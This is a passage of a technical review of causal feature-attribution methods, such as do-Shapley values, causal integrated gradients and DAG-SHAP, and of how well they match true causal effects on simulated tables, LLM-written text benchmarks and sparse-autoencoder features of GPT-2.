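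Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that this holds in general. If every feature is a direct or indirect cause of Y, the do-Shapley values are identifiable if and only if the effect of setting each feature alone is identifiable. An analyst with 20 features therefore needs to check 20 effects instead of about a million. They also use the graph to shorten the calculation. In graph A, setting both features has the same effect as setting X2 alone, since X2 blocks X1's only path to Y. In a chain of 20 features, among the features that are set, only the one closest to Y matters, so there are only 21 different values to compute.

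These results take the graph as given. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) also assumes that every combination of values has some chance of occurring, which would not be true if the data had duplicated columns.

### Why completeness rules out the total effects

| At the input (1, 1) | Graph A | Graph B | Who gets the shared 1.6 in graph A |
|---|---|---|---|
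| IG, marginal Shapley values | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | X2 |
| Causal Shapley values, do-Shapley values | (0.8, 1.2) | (0, 2) | Half each |
| Asymmetric Shapley values (distal), causal integrated gradients, DAG-SHAP | (1.6, 0.4) | (0, 2) | X1 |
| Total effects | (1.6, 2) | (0, 2) | Both, in full |

The total effects in graph A sum to 3.6, but completeness requires the attributions to sum to 2. Complete attributions therefore sum to 1.6 less than the total effects, even with the correct graph, the exact equations and unlimited data. The choice of method only determines which feature's attribution falls short of its total effect.

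Whether total effects satisfy completeness depends on the input as well as the graph. Moving each feature from its average of 0 to its current value has a total effect of 1.6·x1 for X1 and 2·x2 for X2. These effects add up to the prediction, 2·x2, only when x1 is 0. In graph B, X1 has no effect on anything, so no effect is counted twice and the total effects satisfy completeness at every input.

None of the rules for assigning the 1.6 is simply a mistake. Among scores that satisfy completeness, sharing it equally gives the smallest sum of squared differences from the total effects. That sum is 1.28 for (0.8, 1.2) and 2.56 for both (0, 2) and (1.6, 0.4). With more than two features, do-Shapley values are a least-squares fit to the effects of larger sets as well, so they are no longer guaranteed to be the closest match to the total effects of single features.

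Giving the 1.6 to X1 also has a clear meaning. In a linear SCM, each score is then the feature's total effect multiplied by the part of its value that its causes do not explain. The scores are 1.6 · 1 for X1 and 2 · 0.2 for X2. An analyst who knows the unexplained parts can divide by them to recover the total effects, 1.6 and 2. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, also separate what each variable adds from what it inherits from its causes, but they attribute the outcome's variance rather than a single prediction. If the noise in Y has variance 1, the variance of Y in graph A is 5, of which X1 accounts for 2.56, X2's own noise for 1.44 and Y's own noise for 1.

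The choice of rule can reverse the ranking of variables by total effect. In graph A, X2 has the larger total effect. The attributions (0, 2) and (0.8, 1.2) rank it first, but (1.6, 0.4) ranks X1 first. *Causal Integrated Gradients* acknowledges that its method concentrates credit on variables without causes and may underrate intermediate variables. That suits a biologist looking for the gene at the start of a process, but not someone who wants to know which variable to change for the largest effect.

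Some descriptions of these methods obscure the distinction between a feature's score and its total causal effect. Witter and colleagues write that the do-Shapley value "strictly isolates the total causal effect of a feature intervention", and they suggest reading a score as the amount by which a feature raised the outcome. In graph A, moving X1 from 0 to 1 raises Y by 1.6, but reading X1's score this way would give an increase of 0.8.

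Total effects are easier to get than do-Shapley values, because calculating do-Shapley values already includes finding the effect of setting each feature alone, which in graph A is 1.6 for X1 and 2 for X2. Witter and colleagues proved that these effects are identifiable whenever the do-Shapley values are. The Shapley average is useful only for dividing a single outcome among its causes, and turning total effects into shares of that outcome discards information about the effects.

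### Credit for a feature the model never reads

The model f = 2·x2 does not use X1, yet causal Shapley values, distal asymmetric Shapley values, causal integrated gradients and DAG-SHAP all give X1 a nonzero score in graph A. This breaks the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature the model does not use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum objected to conditional Shapley values for the same reason.

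*Causal Integrated Gradients* acknowledges that its method violates the axiom, and says this is deliberate because the method is meant to capture influence from further up the graph. Other papers reformulate the axiom. *Causal Shapley Values* requires a feature to get zero if it contributes nothing either directly or indirectly. Jung and colleagues require a zero only when no intervention on the feature changes the outcome. X1 meets both conditions in graph B, where it gets zero, but meets neither in graph A.

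The reply works for causal Shapley values but not for conditional ones, which give X1 a score of 0.8 in graph B and so violate both the original and the causal form of the axiom.

Which form is useful depends on what the scores are for. Deleting the column for X1 would not change any prediction, so a score of 0.8 or 1.6 would mislead a developer. *Causal Integrated Gradients* accordingly says that its method is not meant for debugging models. But someone who can change X1 in the world needs to know that doing so affects Y, and a score of zero would hide this.

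An audit for discrimination may need both kinds of score. Suppose a lender's model reads income but not sex, and sex affects income. IG gives sex a score of zero, which correctly shows that changing the entry for sex would not change the decision. A graph-aware score can be nonzero, because sex still affects the decision through income. Neither score determines whether that influence is acceptable. Frye and colleagues discuss a definition of fairness that permits it if income is a "resolving variable", through which a sensitive attribute may legitimately act.

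The defence of a nonzero score also depends on the graph being correct. If an analyst supplies graph A when the data came from graph B, X1 gets 0.8 or 1.6 even though the model does not use it and it has no effect on Y. The analyst cannot detect the mistake from the data, because both graphs produce the same data.

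## Does supplying the graph bring attributions closer to true effects?

In graph A, the graph-aware methods bring X1's score closer to its total effect but move X2's score further from X2's total effect. Whether the scores improve overall depends on the graph and on what the evaluator compares them with. Several papers make such comparisons on simulated data, and most report large gains for the method they propose.

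### Random graphs with known equations

The most direct test is a benchmark in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, which compares attributions with how interventions change the model's output. Its random graphs have 100 to 1,000 features and a depth of at most 2. Root features, which have no causes, are pure noise. Every other feature is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and the function is linear, is S-shaped or includes an interaction. The outcome is a random linear combination of a fifth of the features, plus noise, and the model is a Lasso.

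For a feature with value xᵢ and baseline bᵢ, the correct answer is

E[f(X) | do(Xᵢ = xᵢ), other roots] − E[f(X) | do(Xᵢ = bᵢ), other roots]

where the other roots keep their values from the input being explained. In graph A, at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, this gives the total effects, (1.6, 2). The benchmark averages the Spearman correlation between attributions and effects over 100 inputs, and repeats the procedure in five runs.

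On root features, causal integrated gradients (CIG) had a "near-perfect" correlation with the true effects, and causal Shapley values were almost as good. Conditional Shapley values and integrated gradients (IG) were considerably worse. CIG also did best when the benchmark included all features. The paper plots these correlations but does not list their values.

CIG and causal Shapley values used the SCM's true equations, while the other two methods had no causal information. Anyone who has those equations can calculate the effects directly, as the benchmark does. In a second, more realistic run, CIG had only the graph's arrows and learned the equations from data, and the correlations hardly changed.

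The result for roots is nearly guaranteed mathematically. In a linear SCM, a root has no causes to account for its change from the baseline, so CIG's score is the root's total effect times that whole change, which equals the benchmark's correct answer. The match is not perfect, partly because CIG divides an interaction's effect between the two causes, while the benchmark counts it in full for each.

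Causal Shapley values can rank roots in the wrong order. In graph A they give X1 a score of 0.8, half its effect of 1.6, because X1 acts only through X2. A separate root with a direct effect of 1 would score 1 and rank above X1, despite its smaller effect. The benchmark also estimated these values from only ten random feature orders, and from four in the larger graphs, so sampling error probably contributed.

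Evaluating attributions only at the roots does not show how accurate they are for the other features. In graph A, CIG's attribution to the only root is correct, but its full attribution of (1.6, 0.4) ranks the two features' effects in the wrong order, while IG's (0, 2) ranks them correctly. CIG probably did better than IG over all features of the random graphs because the model uses at most about a fifth of them. IG gives nearly zero to the rest, including those with large indirect effects. The non-root features also have their own noise, so CIG still gives them some credit.

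The benchmark's graphs are at most two arrows deep, which is as far as the published software can follow. The benchmark therefore can't reveal the error described earlier, in which a cause further upstream gets no credit.

### Finding regulators in a simulated gene network

The same paper tests CIG on cells simulated with the program Dyngen. A small set of transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off, drives the cells' development. After filtering, each data set has 8,380 to 10,000 cells and about 2,400 genes. A neural network predicts how far each cell has developed, and the test measures how high a method ranks the driving factors. A random ranking scores 0 and the best possible one scores 100.

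CIG scored 97.8 and beat every standard method. The best standard method was a version of SHAP that groups correlated features. Causal Shapley values took too long to compute.

CIG had an advantage here because its graph already shows which genes regulate others. Sorting genes by how many others lie downstream might also have scored well, but the paper does not include that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 97.8 the graph alone would have achieved. The paper does check whether CIG merely reproduces the graph, using six stages of development driven by different factors. CIG ranked the right factors significantly higher in all six stages, DeepSHAP in two and IG in none. CIG's scores therefore depend on the cell as well as the graph.

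What counts as a correct answer matters even more on real data, where the true graph is unknown. In blood cells treated with interferon, CIG ranked the transcription factors that respond to treatment higher than DeepSHAP and IG did. But when the correct answers were the genes whose activity changed, 94–100% of the top ten genes from DeepSHAP and IG were correct, depending on the cell type, compared with 34–52% for CIG.

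### A benchmark that shares its method's rule

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* reports much lower errors for DAG-SHAP than for other Shapley methods. In its synthetic data, X1 and X2 are uniform between 0 and 10, and so are two noise terms, U3 and U4. The other variables are

X3 = X1 + X2 + U3

X4 = X1 + X2 + U4

Y = X1·X3 + X2·X4

This benchmark takes another attribution as the correct answer, rather than the effect of an intervention. It splits X1 into three copies, one for each of its arrows, and splits X2 the same way. It then computes asymmetric causal Shapley values on the new graph and adds up the scores of each feature's copies. Setting one copy is equivalent to DAG-SHAP's intervention on one arrow, and both methods permit the same orders, so the benchmark divides credit by DAG-SHAP's own rule.

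On graph A, the correct attributions under this benchmark would be (1.6, 0.4). DAG-SHAP would have no error, while the actual total effects, (1.6, 2), would have a mean absolute error of 0.8, as would causal Shapley values.

The shared rule favours DAG-SHAP, but it doesn't explain the size of the reported errors. If the model has learned Y exactly, we can work out most of the scores by hand. Asymmetric Shapley values always add X3 after X1 and X2, so X3 gets x1·(u3 − 5), where 5 is the average of U3. In the benchmark, the copy of X1 that acts directly on Y comes after X3 in a quarter of the orders, and X1 then has its average value of 5. X3's score is therefore (¾·x1 + ¼·5)·(u3 − 5). The two scores differ by ¼·(x1 − 5)·(u3 − 5), or about 1.6 on average. The same calculation for the other features and methods gives the last column below, if the copies of a feature vary together in the background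 data:

| Method | Reported error, neural network | Reported error, boosted trees | Error of the exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 4.21 | 0 |
| Marginal Shapley values | 19.80 | 21.30 | About 21 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 31.02 | 32.15 | No simple formula |
| Causal Shapley values | 58.75 | 33.98 | About 11 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 78.92 | 94.09 | About 1.6 |

The calculation reproduces the reported error for marginal Shapley values, which don't need the graph. For the two older graph-aware methods, the reported errors are far too large. Scoring every feature zero would give an error of only about 38. If the copies vary independently, the exact error for asymmetric Shapley values rises to about 5, still far below the reported 78.92. A software fault or poor estimates of the features' distributions would explain these results better than the methods' definitions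 would. Calculated exactly, both older methods are closer to the benchmark than marginal Shapley values are.

The paper's two tests on real data, about income and wages, compute the correct answer in the same way, from an assumed graph. DAG-SHAP's low errors on these tests, such as 0.12 against 0.21 for causal Shapley values on census data, also measure agreement with its own rule.

### Scores for a whole model

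*CAGE* (Breuer, Sauter and colleagues, 2024) applies the causal approach to SAGE, which scores each feature by how much it reduces a model's prediction error over a whole data set. CAGE fills in absent features by intervention. With squared error and noise of variance 1 in Y, knowing both features reduces the error from 5 to 1. CAGE divides this reduction of 4 into (1.28, 2.72) in graph A and (0, 4) in graph B, whereas SAGE gives the same scores for both graphs.

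Breuer and colleagues compared CAGE with SAGE on three small linear SCMs, but did not measure either method's error against true effects. When the features were independent, the two methods agreed. In another SCM, variable 2 was completely determined by variables 1 and 3 and had the largest coefficient in the equation for Y. For a linear model, SAGE ranked variable 2 highest and CAGE ranked it lowest.

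CAGE's ranking is closer to the features' real causal contributions, as Breuer and colleagues believe, only if "contribution" means what a variable adds beyond its causes. Variable 2 gets a low score even though setting it by hand changes Y by the largest coefficient of the three. Breuer and colleagues also link the low score to the rule that causally irrelevant features get zero, but that rule does not apply to a direct cause. If X2 were an exact copy of X1 in graph A, CAGE would give (2, 2).

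The pattern was weaker with neural networks. In the third SCM, a root that caused two other features got only a small score. On real Alzheimer's disease data, with only a partial causal order, CAGE and SAGE gave similar results. Breuer and colleagues suspect that complex models learn correlations and do not use the causal structure.

### Actions that work together

*CAS* (Georgiades and Varnava, 2026) proposes a Causal Attribution Score that explains a real outcome. The analyst names a set of possible actions, and the method uses Shapley values to divide their joint effect, then converts the results into shares. In the paper's simulation, three yes-or-no actions affect Y, and pairs of actions can strengthen or weaken each other. The actions do not cause one another, so the simulation has no indirect effects like the one in graph A.

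They estimated the effects with a random forest in eight runs of 2,200 cases. The average error in the shares was 0.107 for their score and 0.173 for shares based on the effect of each action alone. Their score's advantage grew with the strength of the interactions and disappeared when there were none.

The benchmark again defines the correct answer as a Shapley division, this time of known effects. For a person whose background variables are all zero, action 1 alone raises Y by 1, and adding action 2 brings an extra 0.9 from their interaction. The Shapley value of action 1 includes half of that interaction, so it is 1.45. An analyst who correctly predicts that action 1 alone will raise Y by 1 is therefore off by 0.45 on this benchmark. The higher error of single-action effects mainly shows that they are a different quantity from Shapley values.

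The two approaches differed less in how often they identified the action with the largest Shapley value (80% and 78% of cases). Georgiades and Varnava did not test SHAP or IG in this simulation, so the results do not show how far standard attributions are from the true effects.

### What a wrong graph costs

All these results assume a correct graph, or at least a plausible one. *Causal Integrated Gradients* tests what happens when the graph is wrong by changing a share of its arrows. In the simulated gene network, where CIG scored 97.8 with the correct graph, errors among the driving genes had the following effect:

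| Change to the arrows | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| True arrows removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| True arrows reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

The same changes among background genes, which play no part in development, left every score above 96. Similarly, in the random graphs, removing or reversing arrows lowered scores substantially, while adding arrows had little effect.

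The two-variable example shows why reversed arrows are worse than missing ones. If we remove the arrow from graph A, CIG gives (0, 2), the same as IG, so the analyst loses the benefit of the graph but is no worse off than without a graph. If we reverse the arrow in graph B, CIG gives (1.6, 0.4), although IG would have been exactly right.

The paper suggests that extra arrows do little harm because they match no real dependence in the data, so CIG learns a weight near zero for them. A more general explanation is that once a feature's direct causes are all known, other variables that are not its effects add no information about it, even if they are correlated with it. The extra arrows in the test never run from an effect back to its cause, because that would create a cycle, which the test does not allow.

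This protection fails if the features have a hidden common cause. Suppose a hidden variable produces the whole correlation of 0.8 between X1 and X2, and the analyst wrongly adds an arrow from X1 to X2. CIG then learns a slope of 0.8 and gives X1 a score of 1.6, although X1 has no effect. The protection can also fail when a true cause is missing from the graph. The paper tests extra arrows and missing arrows separately, but not together.

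Large errors in a graph are realistic in biology. The researchers ran a gene-network inference program ten times on the interferon data, changing only the random seed. Of the arrows found by either of any two runs, only 58–60% appeared in both.

A hidden confounder can distort the scores even when every arrow is correct. Besides adding to the affected feature's direct score, it can change the strength that CIG learns for an arrow. Suppose X1 raises X2 by 0.4 per unit and a hidden variable accounts for the rest of their correlation. The learned slope is still 0.8, so X1 gets a score of 1.6, twice its true effect of 0.8.

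In a related test, the researchers hid one of a feature's two causes and compared the indirect effects that CIG learned with those from the true equations. The median error was 74% for equations with interactions and 79% for linear ones, compared with about 29% for each type when both causes were in the graph. CIG ranked features almost as well with learned equations as with the true ones, but an error of 29% would still matter to someone who needs the size of an effect.

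### Learning the graph from data

*Causal SHAP* estimates the graph with the PC algorithm instead of requiring a known one. It also estimates the strength of each arrow, assuming no hidden variables. It then multiplies each feature's causal Shapley value by that feature's share of the total causal strength and rescales the scores to satisfy completeness.

One test simulates lung cancer risk:

risk = 2·smoking + 1.2·stress + noise

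coffee = 2·smoking + stress + noise

Smoking and stress are independent, and coffee drinking is correlated with risk but does not affect it. The PC algorithm found the correct graph, and Causal SHAP gave coffee a score of 0, while two versions of SHAP that ignore the graph gave it 1.8 and 2.0. The graph was easy to find because, unlike Graph A, it has a collider (coffee), which leaves a pattern in the data that reveals the direction of its arrows.

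The correct scores in this test come from ordinary SHAP on a model without coffee. They are 5.22 for smoking and 0.25 for stress, and Causal SHAP gave 5.35 and 0.26. The paper reports a root mean squared error of 0.017 for Causal SHAP, the lowest of any method, but this number is the sum of the squared errors for smoking and stress. Most of the other methods' figures are also such sums, and they leave out the error for coffee. If coffee were counted, Causal SHAP would still have the lowest error, but asymmetric Shapley values would move ahead of ordinary SHAP into second place.

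Even with the correct graph, Causal SHAP's formula counts causal strength twice. If smoking and stress are both one unit above average, they raise the risk by 2 and 1.2, and IG gives them these scores. Causal SHAP multiplies each effect by its share of the total (2/3.2 and 1.2/3.2), which after rescaling gives scores of 2.35 and 0.85. This distortion barely shows in the lung cancer test because smoking accounts for about 95% of the correct total there.

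In a second test, diet and sleep affect heart disease risk only through body mass index. Causal SHAP again had the lowest error, but it gave sleep a score of 2.24, compared with a reference score of 3.64. Because the scores must add up to a fixed total (completeness), part of the credit goes to body mass index. The comparison leaves out the score for body mass index.

On two real medical data sets, the paper adds features in order of importance and measures the model's predictive accuracy (AUROC) at each step. Causal SHAP scored highest on both, but its leads of 0.8594 to 0.8589 and 0.6271 to 0.6263 are much smaller than the variation between runs. Features that predict well also score well on this test, whether or not they are causes. In the simulated lung cancer data, coffee is the best single predictor of risk, so a method that wrongly ranked it first would have an advantage at the first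 step.

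## Do the findings hold for text and language models?

An analyst can change a variable in a table by overwriting one entry. A text has no such entry for a job applicant's education or a diner's opinion of the food, and one sentence may convey several of these things. Researchers who test explanations of text models therefore define a set of concepts and compare the model's predictions on two versions of a text that differ in one concept. The difference between the predictions is the effect that an explanation should recover.

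### Human edits as the reference

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to write the second versions. The workers started from 2,299 restaurant reviews and changed the verdict on food, service, ambiance or noise, leaving the rest alone. This brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five people gave each text a star rating. In a toy example from the paper, a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter has four stars, and the version that calls the lobster terrible has two.

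Most explanation methods did worse than a simple baseline that looks up another review with the desired verdicts and uses the model's prediction for it. For BERT, a language model trained to predict star ratings, the baseline's estimated effects had an average cosine distance of 0.61 from the real ones, on a scale from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite direction). Random estimates had a distance of 1.00, as did TCAV, which measures how fast the prediction changes along a concept's direction inside the network. ConceptSHAP, which computes Shapley values for concepts, had a distance of 1.11.

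TCAV and ConceptSHAP were at a disadvantage because they received no information about which way the concept had changed. Changing the food from good to bad has the opposite effect of changing it from bad to good, so a score that is the same for both changes has an average cosine distance of 1.

Human edits are also an imprecise reference. The collection has 176 pairs of edits made to the same review with the same goal. Most pairs differed by at most one star, but that is large compared with the average effect of changing a verdict from negative to positive, which is 0.72 stars for noise and 1.84 for food. There is also no equation that determines what else would have changed. For example, a diner who got terrible food might have been less generous about the service.

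### Writing the text from an SCM

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses an SCM instead of human editors. It has three data sets: interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts workplace violence; posts on a medical forum, from which it predicts a disease; and personal statements, from which it predicts a job applicant's suitability. In each, equations with random noise set the values of seven or eight concepts, and the language model GPT-4o writes a text that conveys them. GPT-4o also receives a persona (a few facts about the invented author) and a template (an outline taken from real texts or built from stock questions), which both count as noise terms. GPT-4o runs without randomness, so the text depends only on the concept values, persona and template.

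To make a counterfactual text, Toker and colleagues keep every noise term fixed, including the persona and the template, and set one concept to a new value. They then recompute the concepts that depend on it and have GPT-4o write the text again.

One of their examples is a 43-year-old African American man who works as a nurse in a psychiatric department. The intervention makes the nurse a woman. The SCM codes male as 1 and female as 0, and numbers the departments from 0 to 3, with intensive care as 1 and psychiatry as 2. The department is the rounded value of

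0.5·gender + 0.4·race + 0.4 + noise

The code for race is 0 here. If the noise is 0.8, the sum is 1.7 for the man, which rounds to psychiatry, and 1.2 for the woman, which rounds to intensive care. In the published counterfactual, the woman also works in intensive care, while her age, race, licence, years of experience and seniority are the same as the man's. She too started learning Spanish after turning 40, because that fact comes from the persona.

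The level of violence is the rounded value of

0.5·(gender + department) − 0.2·(age + race + licence + tenure + seniority) + 0.8 + noise

Before rounding, it falls by 1. Half of the drop is the direct effect of gender and half comes through the department, so an explanation that held the department fixed would miss half of the total effect.

Toker and colleagues do not compare explanations with this change in violence, however. They use the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE), which is the change in the explained model's prediction:

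ICaCE = f(counterfactual text) − f(original text)

Here f gives a probability for each class. An intervention's effects propagate through the SCM, but the outcome measured is the model's output. In the medical posts, the disease causes the symptoms, not the reverse. Changing a symptom therefore has no effect on the disease, but it can change the model's prediction a great deal, and that change is the correct answer in this benchmark.

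### Error distance and order-faithfulness

Suppose a model's probabilities for no violence, verbal violence and physical violence are (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for the man and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) for the woman. The ICaCE of gender is the difference, (0.2, 0.2, −0.4). Suppose also that a change in seniority has a smaller effect, and that an explanation method estimates both:

| | No violence | Verbal | Physical |
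|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, true effect | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Gender, explanation | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Seniority, true effect | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Seniority, explanation | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |

The error distance averages three numbers: the cosine distance between the true and estimated effects, the length of the difference between them, and the difference between their lengths. For gender, the explanation's estimate has the right direction but half the true size, so the three numbers are 0, 0.24 and 0.24, and their average is 0.16.

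Order-faithfulness ignores the sizes of the effects and considers only their order. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) calls a method order-faithful if it ranks one concept change above another exactly when its true effect is larger. Toker and colleagues turn this into a score, the share of classes for which the explanation puts two changes in the right order. In the table, gender raises the probability of no violence more than seniority does, but the explanation ranks them the other way round. It ranks them correctly for the other two classes, so the score is ⅔.

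Gat and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the observed data is order-faithful for every SCM. Their proof adds a hidden confounder that reverses the order of two effects but leaves the method's scores unchanged, much as reversing an arrow turns graph A into graph B without changing the data. They also prove that approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful if the approximations are right on average, which is hard to ensure for texts.

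### Matching beat the other families

Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five models. They fine-tuned three of the models on data from the SCMs (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5) and only gave instructions to the other two (Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, both from 2024). The methods belong to four families:

- **Matching** finds texts from the same SCM that have the new concept value and otherwise resemble the original, and uses the model's predictions for the three closest.
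- **Generated counterfactuals** are edits of the original text by another language model, Gemini-1.5-Pro.
- **Erasure** removes the linear trace of a concept from the model's internal representation. Toker and colleagues applied it only to the fine-tuned models and the medical posts, where a symptom can simply be absent.
- **Attribution** is a combination of ConceptSHAP and TCAV, which gives one ranking of the concepts for a whole model. They applied it only to the fine-tuned models.

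The following table gives error distance (lower is better) and then order-faithfulness (higher is better), averaged over the models:

| Method | Nurses | Diseases | Job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained to predict the outcome | 0.32 / 0.76 | 0.36 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.72 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.40 / 0.73 | 0.44 / 0.70 | 0.47 / 0.66 |
| Matching on general similarity of the texts | 0.51 / 0.63 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.50 / 0.62 |
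| Generated counterfactuals | 0.47 / 0.58 | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Erasure | | 0.65 / 0.46 | |

The best-performing method's lead depends on the model being explained. The method's encoder is a fine-tuned DeBERTa. When the explained model was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, the method's error distance was 0.16, compared with 0.34 for matching on concept values. When the explained model was GPT-4o, the error distances were 0.48 and 0.52.

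It is also unclear why this method works so well. An encoder trained to predict the outcome should place texts with similar predictions close together, so the nearest match would get nearly the same prediction as the original, and the estimated effect would be close to zero. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the task makes the matches more meaningful, but that doesn't explain why the method avoids this problem.

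The poor result for generated counterfactuals reverses Gat and colleagues' earlier finding that edits by a language model gave the best explanations on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues think the edits did well there because CEBaB's reference texts were themselves edits, and a language model edits a short review much as a person does. Gemini also did not have the SCM's equations, so its edits could not reflect that a female nurse would have worked in a different department.

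The choice of prompt cannot explain the result. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts for Gemini on the personal statements and kept the one that specified which concepts to hold fixed and which might change. They call it the best, but it came third in their comparison. Even the prompt that did best had an error distance of 0.54 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58 on the fine-tuned models, much worse than the best matching method's 0.28 and 0.79.

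Some of the order-faithfulness scores are too low to be explained by random guessing. For Llama-3.1 on the medical posts, generated counterfactuals scored 0.10, while random guessing would get about half of the comparisons right. Ties may be the reason. If two edits both leave the prediction unchanged, both estimated effects are zero, so there is no estimated order to match the true one.

ConceptSHAP is the closest of these methods to the feature attributions in the rest of the literature, and it did no better than chance. On the three fine-tuned models, it put 44% of concept pairs in the right order for nurses, 33% for diseases and 46% for job applicants. The best matching method got 92%, 86% and 85%. The main problem is unlikely to be that Shapley values can miss indirect effects when they ignore the causal graph. ConceptSHAP did worst on the medical posts, where there are few indirect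 effects because most symptoms do not affect one another.

### Are language models less sensitive to race and gender?

The same counterfactual texts show how strongly each model reacts to a concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities and compare the total with the effect on the outcome in the SCM:

| Concept | SCM | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses: race | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
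| Nurses: gender | 1.27 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Nurses: age | 1.15 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Nurses: department | 1.23 | 1.20 | 0.23 |
| Applicants: race | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Applicants: gender | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Applicants: education | 1.36 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Applicants: certificates | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

They conclude that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 are less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to be. The results only weakly support this. GPT-4o reacted more strongly to a nurse's race than the SCM did. For job applicants, it reacted to race about two thirds as strongly as the SCM, but only half as strongly to education and less than half as strongly to certificates. Llama-3.1 barely reacted to anything about the nurses, including the department. Neither model was trained on data from the SCMs, so there was no reason to expect their reactions to match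 the SCMs' effects. Qwen-2.5, which was fine-tuned on such data, came much closer for nurses, with 1.31 for both gender and department.

For job applicants, race and gender affect suitability only through education. The counterfactual for a different race can therefore also have a different degree, which would change the output even of a model that doesn't use race. Some personal statements may also not mention the concept. Human readers found only 85% of the concept values in them, compared with 98% in the nurse interviews, and Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive content.

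### The writing model is part of the ground truth

The true effects in a simulated table depend only on the equations, but in LIBERTy they also depend on how GPT-4o words the text. The male nurse in the earlier example trained as a registered nurse before choosing a more junior licence, while the female nurse held the junior licence from the start, and the SCM has no variable for this difference. When Toker and colleagues raised a job applicant's socioeconomic background from low to medium, GPT-4o added a sentence about opportunities to lead teams. If a screening model gives weight to leadership, the benchmark counts the resulting change in its output as an effect of socioeconomic background.

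A different writing model would therefore produce different "true" effects from the same equations. Toker and colleagues mention the alternative of averaging over several texts for each set of concept values. This would cancel random differences in wording but not a consistent tendency, such as giving better-off applicants more leadership experience. GPT-4o is also one of the explained models, which adds a further problem because it may respond differently to its own text than to text written by people.

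Toker and colleagues reply that a benchmark of this kind doesn't need to resemble the world, because an explanation only has to be faithful to the model. This is a fair defence of unrealistic equations, but it doesn't answer the objection about wording, which is that the measured effect may not be due to the concept at all.

The designer's choice of concepts also limits text benchmarks. A model of tabular data receives only the table's columns, but a text has other properties, such as tone, length and style, that the designer may not have listed. If a model relies mainly on tone and tone is not listed, the explanation cannot credit it, and the benchmark cannot detect the omission.

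### Variables inside a language model

Some researchers take the concepts from the language model itself instead of choosing them by hand. At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, which are hard to interpret one by one. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite this list as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and its activation is its weight in the sum, which is zero for most features on any one token. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject or tone.

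Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attributions find the features that matter. They ran sentences from film reviews through GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using a dictionary of 32,768 features at one layer. They then trained two probes, or small classifiers, to predict from the activations at the last token whether a sentence is positive. One probe was linear and 76% accurate, and the other was a small neural network that used 116 features and was 74% accurate. They computed SHAP, IG and gradient × input scores for both.

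To measure the true effects, the study changed one feature inside GPT-2, either setting it to zero or adding to it, and recorded how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The attribution scores, however, explain a probe's output rather than GPT-2's, and a probe can rely on a feature that has no influence on GPT-2's next word.

The table shows the Spearman correlation, across the 116 features, between each feature's score and the effect Xie and Al-Moubayed measured when they added to that feature at the last token. "Size" ignores signs and "direction" includes them. An asterisk marks correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

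| Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: SHAP, IG and gradient × input (identical) | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear probe: weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural probe: SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural probe: IG | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural probe: gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Neural probe: weights | −0.01 | No sign |

Four of the eleven correlations remained significant after correction, and all four are modest. When the researchers changed the feature at every token instead, none remained significant for the neural probe. They also repeated the test with ten random draws of 20 features, and no correlation was significant after correction. This is weak evidence against a correlation, because with 20 features a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant even before correction. For SHAP on the linear probe, the correlation averaged 0.26 over the ten draws, the same as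 for all 116 features.

On the neural probe, the three attribution methods agreed much more closely with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) than with the effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement among methods is no evidence that they have found the causes. The same problem arose in graph A, where IG and DeepLIFT agreed on a score of 0 for X1.

Averaging the SHAP scores explains the failure on direction more simply than a fault in SHAP does. For a linear model such as the probe, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, here taken over 100 background sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed average this score over 2,000 sentences from the same source. Apart from sampling error, the differences average to zero, so the sign of the averaged score is close to random. In graph A, the average of 2·x2 over all inputs is also zero, although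 X2 has an effect of 2. The probe's weights keep their signs, and they had the highest correlation in the table. The three attribution methods used the same background sentences, so a shared sampling error may also account for some of their agreement.

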